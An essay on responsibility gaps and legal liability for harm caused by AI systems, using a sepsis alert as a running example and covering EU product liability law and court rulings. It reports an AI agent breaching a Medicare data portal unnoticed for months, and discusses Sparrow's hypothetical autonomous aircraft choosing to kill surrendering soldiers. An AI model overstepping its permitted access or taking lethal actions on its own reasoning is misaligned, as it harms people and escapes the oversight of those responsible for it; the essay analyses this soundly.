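The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, described an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The elevator has been changing its own settings since its installation, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

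1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what produced it and knew, or should have known, that it might follow.
2. Nobody who built, deployed or used the system could predict or control the harmful output.
3. Their ignorance and lack of control were not their own fault.
4. So none of them is to blame.
5. The system can't be to blame either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
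6. Yet somebody ought to be responsible for this harm.

Without step 6, the harm would be only an accident. Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars while a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss. He says less about why we can't treat the elevator the same way, beyond warning that such cases will become more common.

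Step 2 is most plausible for machines that keep learning while people use them, because such machines have to make mistakes to improve. The sepsis model's weights stay fixed until the company retrains it, so its engineers could have run it on any patient they thought of. For a model like that, the only support for step 2 is the model's opacity.

### Surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gives a stronger reason for step 6. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its software recognises that they are surrendering but has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft and the aircraft itself, but finds none of these satisfactory. The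 more the decision was the machine's own, the less fair it seems to hold the programmers or the officer responsible, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat the enemy "like vermin", and we deny grieving relatives an answer about who killed them and why. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies to a later version of his argument, denying that using autonomous weapons differs from using widely accepted ones in the respect shown to enemy soldiers.

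Sparrow's example is persuasive largely because its machine has something like values of its own. Weapons in use so far are much simpler. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, cites a United Nations panel's report that a drone called the Kargu-2 may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. The Kargu-2 uses machine learning to classify objects in images. If it attacks the wrong person, we have no reason to think it had a motive, so the argument for a responsibility gap has to rest on unpredictability, as it does for the elevator.

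Oimann separates easy cases, in which someone uses a weapon as a tool to commit a crime, from hard cases, in which no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Only hard cases can produce a responsibility gap.

One safeguard is to have a person approve each attack. In an example from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who checks the video sees the mistake. If the same program controls a weapon that fires by itself, its users may not know which mistakes to guard against. Sparrow thinks human approval will solve the problem only for a while, because battles are getting faster and armies will be under pressure to stop requiring approval. Approval may also achieve little if the person rarely disagrees with the program. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians mostly followed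 a biased model's bad advice.

### When ignorance is somebody's fault

Critics of the argument often attack step 3. A driver who runs a red light can't excuse herself by saying she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Likewise, a hospital that never tested its alert can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the patients the alert missed. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for something a person culpably does that leaves her knowing less than she should, such as a manager telling staff to stop recording missed cases.

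Defenders of the responsibility gap can ask when the ignorance became culpable. Suppose a manager never checked the alert on surgical patients because it never occurred to her that they might differ. Her failure to check also came from ignorance, so blaming her for it requires some earlier fault. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that the search for that fault has to end with someone knowingly doing wrong, and that we can rarely be confident that it does. But this would excuse a lot of ordinary negligence, such as a surgeon forgetting to count the sponges. Thinking to ask whether surgical patients differ is part of a manager's job, and most people would blame her for not doing it.

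Lang and colleagues raise a different difficulty with the case of a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has been wrong when he disagreed with the system before, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. By using the system, he gives up insight into the reasons for the diagnosis. If he had refused, he would have remained exposed to human error and bias without knowing where they had distorted his judgment. Lang and colleagues say he would have been "culpably ignorant" of something either way, though they don't think he is to blame for the system's error. "Culpably" seems the wrong word if he couldn't avoid ignorance and chose the better option.

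The doctor may still be to blame for skipping the biopsy, even if it was reasonable to believe the system. Suppose the system is right in 90% of their disagreements. Then there is a 10% chance that this tumour is malignant. In breast imaging, for example, doctors generally recommend a biopsy once the chance of cancer is above 2%.

### Foreseeing the kind of failure

A man with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, and he couldn't have known that morning when one would come. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that he is responsible anyway, because he knew the risk when he chose to drive. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car can't predict which cyclist it will hit, but she can predict that such cars will sometimes hit cyclists. If this is right, blame depends on the control and knowledge a person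 has when she decides to use the system. Step 2 is about a particular output much later, so it can't be combined with step 1 to rule out blame.

This reply works only if the kind of failure is narrow enough to act on. Everyone knows that thermometers are sometimes wrong, but that knowledge doesn't make every nurse who uses one blameworthy. A warning that "the alert may miss patients after bowel surgery" is much more useful, because a nurse who knows it can check those patients herself. Most strange errors happen before anyone has described them even this specifically, and the chapter accepts that a gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable.

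The epileptic driver also had a safer option, which was not to drive. Suppose the self-driving car hits cyclists half as often as its owner would. She took a foreseeable risk by using it, but driving herself would have doubled that risk. Foreseeing this kind of harm makes her answerable for her choice but doesn't make the choice a bad one.

### Accepting the blame in advance

Another reply treats deployment as a gamble. A commander sends out a weapon knowing that it may do something nobody foresaw, hopes that it won't, and accepts that he will be morally responsible if it does. Some supporters of this view allow the gamble with weapons meant to disable equipment but not with weapons meant to kill. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens make the related proposal that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for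 whatever autonomous robots do.

But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it. If a minister signs for every robot in the army, and one of them kills a family because of a fault she had no way of learning about, punishing her seems like punishing someone just for volunteering. Sparrow asks for someone we can *justly* hold responsible. Signing doesn't make the minister such a person, and the family never agreed to the risk she accepted.

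The reply is more convincing when the gambler knew the odds and could have refused the bet. A commander who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 200 attacks, and uses it in a crowded town, has made a decision we can judge. Having no idea of the odds is mainly a reason not to use the weapon.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsible people. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive off. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he was driving carefully and couldn't stop. Kiener proposes that a person owes an answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

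In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has written software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both owe an answer, and so may testers, interface designers, regulators and executives. Nobody has the time to question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

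A model's opacity does little to prevent such answers. The hospital can tell the family why it bought the system, what it tested and who chose the threshold, even if nobody can explain why the man scored 0.2.

Defenders of the gap can grant all this and say that there is still no one to *blame*. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. This seems right for the lorry driver, but in Sparrow's case it would hardly seem enough for forty engineers to tell the soldiers' families that they had each done their best. That reaction may partly come from picturing the aircraft as a murderer, though. If the same soldiers died because a program confused a white flag with a rocket launcher, forty honest answers and a repaired program might be most of what anyone could reasonably ask for.

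Lang and colleagues think there is a real responsibility gap and want people to take responsibility voluntarily. They divide the work according to who is closest to it. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system to patients and answer for past harm, while developers would try to anticipate errors and keep them from recurring. Refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy. This helps with Kiener's dilemma, because people who volunteer can't complain of being singled out.

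Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that sent a 12-year-old boy home in 2012, shortly before he died of sepsis. The hospital then changed its discharge policy and required extra checklists. This protected later patients, and the hospital also owed it to the boy and his family. Lang and colleagues worry that a black box rules out such a response, since nobody can find out why it failed or instruct it not to fail again. This is too pessimistic, because a company can retrain a model on similar patients and check whether it still misses them, and a hospital can tell nurses not to rely on the alert after certain operations.

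Admitting fault is riskier, because "It was my fault" is false if the doctor did nothing wrong, and the family may take it literally. A promise to investigate and report back would be honest and useful.

### A bomb with two switches

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines the knowledge condition as a comparison of probabilities. The definition is meant for AI systems, but its examples are about people. In one, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. The second believes there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch, and turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. The first leaves his off, and the bomb explodes.

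The second assassin is obviously responsible. But an earlier definition by Braham and van Hees, which compares how likely each choice was to *cause* the outcome, excuses him because of the wiring. One detonator works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, so leaving the second switch off would help to trigger it. Another works whenever the first switch is on, whatever the second assassin does. A third works only if the second switch is on and the first is off. For the second assassin, this gives:

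| His choice | Chance that the bomb explodes | Chance that his choice is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 100% | 40% |
| Switch off | 60% | 60% |

Turning on the switch made him less likely to be a cause of the explosion but made the explosion more likely. Beckers therefore compares the chances of the outcome first. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that some other action would have made it less likely. The chance of being a cause matters only when the chances of the outcome are equal. Suppose each member of a ten-person firing squad is sure that the others will shoot. No member can change the prisoner's chance of dying, but each could avoid being a cause of the death by not shooting, so all ten are responsible. Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility, and the second assassin's degree is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

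Suppose the hospital believes that 3% of patients like the man die of sepsis without the alert, 2% with it, and 1.5% with the alert and an extra check every two hours. It used only the alert. If that choice caused his death, the hospital is responsible on this definition, though only to a degree of 0.005. Almost any hospital could reduce a risk slightly by spending more, so the standard is very demanding. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame and leaves it to a theory of blame to account for the costs of acting differently.

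A more serious problem is that the formula uses the agent's own probabilities. A hospital that sincerely believes no other arrangement would be safer escapes responsibility, even if it never tested its alert. Beckers introduces the condition by saying that the agent should have been *able* to foresee the outcome, but the formula doesn't capture this. We could repair the formula by using the probabilities the hospital would have had if it had tested the alert.

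### Four ways to miss the same patient

We can test whether it matters if uncertainty is epistemic or reflects real indeterminacy by keeping the harm the same and changing only its source. In each of these cases, the man gets no alert and dies, and an alert would have saved him.

| Why there was no alert | Who is to blame | Who owes an answer | Who had a duty to find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that an affordable test would have found | Whoever should have run the test | Developer and hospital | Developer and hospital, before using it |
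| A known rate of missed patients, with no way to tell which | Nobody, if the rate was acceptable and staff knew it | Developer and hospital | Hospital, by checking that the rate stays the same |
| A fault that no existing test could find | Nobody | Developer and hospital | Developer, once the death reveals the fault |
| A choice made by physical noise | Whoever allowed the choice to be random, if a safer setting was available | Developer and hospital | Developer and hospital, about how often it chooses badly |

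In the case where testing was affordable, the alert misses 30% of sepsis cases after bowel surgery and 5% of other cases. The hospital has ten thousand old records, and an analyst could have found the problem in two weeks for $20,000. Suppose that before testing there was a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would kill three patients a year. The test would prevent 0.3 deaths a year on average, at a cost of under $70,000 per death prevented in the first year. That is cheap for a hospital, so the managers who skipped the test are to blame, even though they couldn't have known which patient would die. The nurse isn't to blame, because she had no way to run the test and could reasonably assume that someone had.

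In the known-rate case, the alert misses 5% of sepsis patients in every group anyone has thought to check, whereas nurses working without it miss 8%. Matthias says that such a statistic isn't a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. A nurse can't use it to work out which patient to worry about. But the hospital can use it to understand what it is choosing, and we can judge that choice as we can judge a surgeon's decision to offer an operation that kills 2% of patients. Lang and colleagues rightly object that meeting an accepted standard doesn't show that the standard is morally good enough. If the hospital could have cut the rate to 4% at little cost, or if it told its nurses that the alert catches everyone, somebody is to blame.

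A fault that no existing test could find is the best candidate for a real responsibility gap. Suppose a man dies because a hospital's model fails only when a patient is taking a particular new drug and has two unusual blood results. The model's weights already determined this failure before he arrived, so the uncertainty was entirely epistemic. But nobody could have removed it in time, so nobody is to blame for not knowing. Managers who know that models often have undiscovered faults may still be to blame if they cut the nurses' rounds because they had bought the model. The man's death also changes what people ought to know. If the company that sold the model learns of the fault and doesn't warn other hospitals, it will be to blame for the next death.

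As for the noise, suppose the hospital uses the agent that can page a doctor, and it has a 2% chance of choosing "wait" for this patient. If the random number comes from a device that measures photons, perhaps nothing determined the choice in advance. If it comes from a pseudo-random generator, a seed determined the choice, but no one had any reason to look it up, so everyone involved acted just as well or as badly as in the first case. In both cases, somebody left the agent choosing at random when it could have chosen the likelier option, "page", and blame depends on that. If always choosing the likelier option would have been safer overall and had no drawbacks, no one can use the noise as an excuse.

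Lang and colleagues report a similar point from Ezio Di Nucci, that clinicians who let an AI system run a lottery for scarce treatment are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. A lottery is a bad way to decide whether a man with failing organs sees a doctor when one is free, though it may be a fair way to allocate the last bed in intensive care.

So whatever the source of the uncertainty, blame depends on whether someone could reasonably have learned or done something that would have made the death less likely. The affordable test and the undiscoverable fault both involve epistemic uncertainty, but someone is to blame only in the case of the affordable test. The pseudo-random generator's choice was fixed in advance and the photon device's was not, but the people who use them are equally blameworthy.

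The distinction matters more to an investigator. After an undiscoverable fault, there is a pattern in the weights that she may eventually find. But if physical noise determined the choice, there may be no reason why that number came up, so she should ask why the chance of waiting was 2%.

Vagueness can affect blame more directly. If there is no fact about whether the man had sepsis at two in the morning, nobody can have failed to detect sepsis at that time. His family could still ask why no one came when his blood pressure had been falling since midnight.

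### Randomness as an excuse

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers make it easier for people to avoid answering for harm by treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the machine. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that machine learning makes these excuses more plausible. Suppose a program that detects tumours is 94% accurate, as its makers promised. When it misses a tumour, they can say it is performing as expected. If the patient replies that this doesn't excuse the mistake in her case, they can call the mistake a bug. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company can alternate between these two excuses indefinitely.

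A program can have the promised overall error rate and still make avoidable mistakes, such as a cluster from one old scanner. Someone also decided that 94% was good enough to start selling the program. That may have been a good decision, but people can still ask for the reasons behind it.

Randomness in training can also serve as an excuse. A company may blame a missed tumour on the random order of its training images. That order may explain why one patient was unlucky, but it doesn't explain why the company let her diagnosis depend so much on chance. Its engineers chose whether to train one model or twenty, and whether to check how much the models disagreed.

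"The algorithm" may have caused a mistake, but Nissenbaum compared blaming it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but doesn't intend anything. Cooper and colleagues say that makers also sometimes blame users for misusing a product when its design misled those users about what it could do, and cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Many researchers treated unfair discrimination by learned systems as a fault to fix, rather than dismissing it as one more statistical error, and developed training methods to reduce it. Their work made it harder to use the excuse that no one foresaw the output.

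Cooper and colleagues say that when the excuse succeeds, the victims bear the harm of "bad luck". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that even a real gap might not be a moral disaster, because engineers can often repair a system without punishing anybody, and a funeral can show respect for the dead. Both points are true, but a family that can't make sense of a death doesn't know whether they have suffered a misfortune or a wrong, and so whether to be angry as well as sad. They can't challenge a decision if they don't know who made it, and an apology means little if the person giving it can't say what went wrong.

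Families may also be unable to tell that others have been affected in the same way. If the alert misses patients from one part of the city twice as often as patients from elsewhere, each bereaved family there sees only one death, which looks like bad luck. Someone has to compare the missed cases to find the pattern, and a hospital that has attributed each case to chance is unlikely to do so.

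## Who is liable when the output cannot be explained

If someone dies and the family sues, the court will decide who has to pay, which is a different question from who is to blame. The court may order a company to pay even if nobody was morally at fault. It may also find that a careless manager owes nothing because the family can't prove what she did.

### What the family has to prove

Most legal systems offer an injured person two main routes. In a negligence claim, the family has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. Under strict product liability, nobody's carelessness matters, but the family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. The damage itself is easy to prove here. Opacity gets in the way of the rest:

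| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the family can sue | Company, hospital or staff | Mainly the company |
| What went wrong | Somebody took too little care | The system was less safe than people can rightly expect |
| What opacity hides | Which test would have revealed the problem | Whether the 0.2 was a fault or an unavoidable miss |
| Causation | Proper care would have saved him | A sound system would have saved him |

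The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

A $20,000 test that prevents 0.3 deaths a year easily meets this standard. But the family also has to show that the test would have found this fault, which is hard when nobody can explain why the man scored 0.2.

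Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the judges held that this doesn't normally happen unless somebody has been careless. That reasoning doesn't work for the sepsis alert, because even the most careful company's model will miss some patients. Juries may infer carelessness anyway. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

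Causation is a problem on either route. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a properly working system would have sent an alert, an 80% chance that a doctor would then have come in time, and a 65% chance that treatment would have saved the man. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.65, or about 47%. English and American courts usually require more than 50%, so a court that multiplied the chances would reject the claim.

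Only the 90% figure depends on the model, and it may not have a single correct value. If 45 of 100 equally accurate models would have sent an alert, the answer depends on which of them counts as the "sound system" the man should have had.

### One death under two rules

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in 1980. In his analysis, both can give a company good reason to take care, but they differ in who pays for the accidents that remain. Here is an invented example for a company that sells the alert to many hospitals, in millions of dollars a year:

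| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Company's total cost under negligence | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each type of patient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Every combination of drugs as well | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

Testing each type of patient costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so a court using Hand's formula would require it. Testing every combination of drugs costs another $3 million and prevents only $0.5 million of harm, so the court wouldn't require that. Under both negligence and strict liability, the company pays least by testing only each type of patient. The remaining $2 million of harm falls on the families under the negligence rule and on the company under strict liability.

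Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to other people. In the example, his question is about the $2 million.

The figures in the table apply only if families can prove their cases. If the system is so opaque that only one claim in ten succeeds, a company that skips the test expects to pay $0.5 million under either rule, which is less than the test costs. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because a defect can be as hard to prove as carelessness. The rules about proof therefore matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

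### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes both. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text agreed that September, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, or introductory paragraphs, legislators wanted the rules to apply to AI systems whether a customer installs the program or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity.

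The company that built the alert is liable as its manufacturer. A firm that sells somebody else's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. A hospital may count as one too if it substantially changes the system by retraining the model on its own patients' data without the company's consent. Epic's customers learned that such retraining may be medically sensible, so a hospital would be wise to get that consent in writing.

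A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Two of the factors that courts must consider are especially relevant to the alert: whether it can keep learning after sale, and whether, as a product meant to prevent damage, like a smoke alarm, it failed to do so. On the first factor, according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On the second, the alert did fail, but that doesn't settle whether it is defective, because the court must consider all the circumstances and nobody can rightly expect an alert to catch every case.

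A warning that "this system may miss some patients" wouldn't protect the company if the system is otherwise defective. The nurse's failure to check on the man wouldn't reduce what the company owes the family either, though the company might be able to recover some of the money from others liable for the death.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. This excludes an applicant whom a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, as well as the purely financial losses in Matthias's story, although the recital on unexpected behaviour fits his elevator example. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be strictly liable for injuries but not for financial losses. JPMorgan leaves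 its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

### When the evidence explains nothing

Under the directive, the family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if it presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

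That works against secrecy, but the company in the sepsis case has already handed over everything. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. A mistaken score of 0.2 isn't an obvious malfunction.

The family's best hope is a rule that requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold. Despite the disclosure, proof must still be excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the family must show that what it is trying to prove is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to prove.

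The family still has to show that a defect is likely, and one death may not be enough. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the alert has a fault that makes it miss 30% of sepsis cases after bowel surgery, and otherwise it misses 5%. After one missed patient, the probability of the fault is:

(0.1 × 0.30) ÷ (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%

If the alert also misses the next such patient who develops sepsis, the probability rises to 80%. The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for "likely", but the second family would have a much stronger case than the first. So the families need the hospital's records of other patients the alert missed more than an explanation of the model's weights.

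The company can rebut the presumption without explaining any individual score, for instance by showing that its model misses surgical patients no more often than other patients. If it has never counted these misses, it may be unable to rebut the presumption, which gives it a good reason to count them.

### A fault that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence matters most for faults that no existing test could find, such as one involving a new drug and two unusual blood results.

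The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the defence fails if a published method would have revealed the fault, even if nobody at the company had heard of it. The relevant period also includes the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control, which continues as long as the company can send updates. As researchers get better at interpreting neural networks, the defence should get harder to use.

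It is less clear whether the defence requires the general risk to be undiscoverable or only the defect in a particular product. In 2001 an English court applying the 1985 directive ruled on claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some bags of blood carried the infection but could not tell which. The judge rejected the defence because the general risk was known.

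A family could argue that everyone likewise knows that neural networks miss some patients. The comparison is imperfect, because the infected bags differed from the normal ones, whereas every copy of the model has the same fault. If general knowledge that networks make mistakes were enough to defeat the defence, it would never apply to machine learning. It seems fairer to ask whether anyone could have discovered that the model fails for a describable group of patients. Under that test, the defence would fail for the patients after bowel surgery, but might succeed for the patient on the new drug.

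Physical noise would be a poor basis for the defence. If an agent has a 2% chance of choosing "wait", repeated tests can reveal that probability, even if no one can predict any single choice.

### Four days before the deadline

Member states may exclude this defence, within limits. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, listed nine that were keeping it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law doesn't include the defence, so a company could be liable there for an undiscoverable fault that it wouldn't be liable for in Germany.

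Many states were behind schedule in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known progress. It noted that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumption easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows the looser wording.

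Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that it was published on 27 October. In Austria, the government's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

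A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. In a state that misses the deadline for putting it into national law, an injured person must rely on the existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She may also be able to claim compensation from the state.

The old rules will matter for years because they still apply to products that companies put on the market before 9 December 2026. If the hospital bought its alert in 2024, the family may first have to argue that software is a product. But software that has been substantially modified by an update or retraining counts as a new product, so retraining an old model could bring it under the new law.

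### A right to an explanation

European law also gives some people a right to an explanation even if they don't sue for damages. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that data protection law entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret,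 it has to give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Changing one input and comparing the outputs is a sensible test for an opaque model, because anyone who can run the model can do it. However, the comparison doesn't show that the original result was right.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds two duties. High-risk systems must automatically log events, and companies and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. These systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring and policing, but the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

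The original timetable started on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, this logging requirement doesn't yet apply to a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device.

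The delay also weakens the liability rules. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that safety law requires, so the presumption can't apply until there is such a requirement.

Neither right to an explanation helps the dead man's family much. EU data protection law doesn't cover the data of the dead, and its right to an explanation applies only to fully automated decisions, whereas a nurse was involved here. The AI Act's right applies only to listed uses, which don't include alerts that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

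### The people who must explain may not have the evidence

Someone with a clear duty to explain a decision may be unable to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes how a single decision may depend on a company's own rules, its software supplier, a cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model. Each may hold part of the evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Engineers need some of these details to repeat a run.

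Suppose a lender uses a scoring service built on a hosted language model, and the host replaced the model in September. A customer who was refused a loan in August asks for an explanation in November. The lender owes her one, but only the host might still be able to run the old model, and the host has no contract with her.

Disclosure under the directive doesn't fully solve this, because a defendant has to hand over only the evidence at its disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, and then ask that company for evidence, but only if she knows the component exists. It is better to settle this before anyone gets hurt, when the hospital can refuse to buy a system unless its suppliers agree to keep the records and share them.

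### Blaming the machine in court

California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits the defences available when someone claims that AI has harmed them. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A California hospital couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to wait, but it could argue that no reasonable hospital would have known the agent might wait. That argument concerns what people should have known, which is what the dispute should be about.

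Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier argues that a company would be liable if it hired people to write inaccurate summaries, so it should also be liable when its AI writes them.

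Opacity is much less of an obstacle when the output is a false statement of fact. If an AI summary falsely calls a man a sex offender, as the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says Google's did to him, he can show that it is false without knowing why the model wrote it. The family in the sepsis case can't disprove a score of 0.2 by showing that the man got sepsis, because a patient with a 20% risk can still get it.

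Schneier expects the ruling to be costly for Google if it stands. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary, and he accepts that most of the errors are harmless. But a company that makes even a small fraction of that many errors has a strong reason to find out which ones hurt people.

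People affected by an AI system's actions may not know there is anything to ask about, as happened in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules.

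The government had to answer to the public for the portal, but OpenAI was better placed to explain what its agent had done. For about three months, no one could hold either of them to account. If the same thing happened in Europe, the new directive would probably not help, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count as damage. If the agent was still in testing, its developer could also argue that it had never put a product on the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing.

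### For and against strict liability

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a hospital that used a defective system, or a bank that lost a customer's money, so still depend mostly on national law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

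Opponents of stricter liability worry about the cost. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, pointed to the financial burden the new product liability law places on manufacturers, particularly component makers. In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's chamber of commerce (DIHK) called for procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. Januschewsky, who is about to release an email app, thinks the product liability directive matters more to very small software firms than the AI Act does.

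A more serious objection is that strict liability can discourage people from using a product that saves lives. Suppose nurses working alone miss 80 of every 1,000 sepsis patients, and the alert reduces this to 50. If the company had to pay $1 million for every patient its alert missed, it would owe $50 million even though its product had prevented 30 misses, and it would have to charge hospitals enough to cover that. A hospital without the alert pays nothing for the 80 missed patients unless somebody was negligent, so it might decide not to buy the alert, and 30 more patients would go untreated. Being more careful wouldn't help the company if the remaining 50 cases were impossible to detect.

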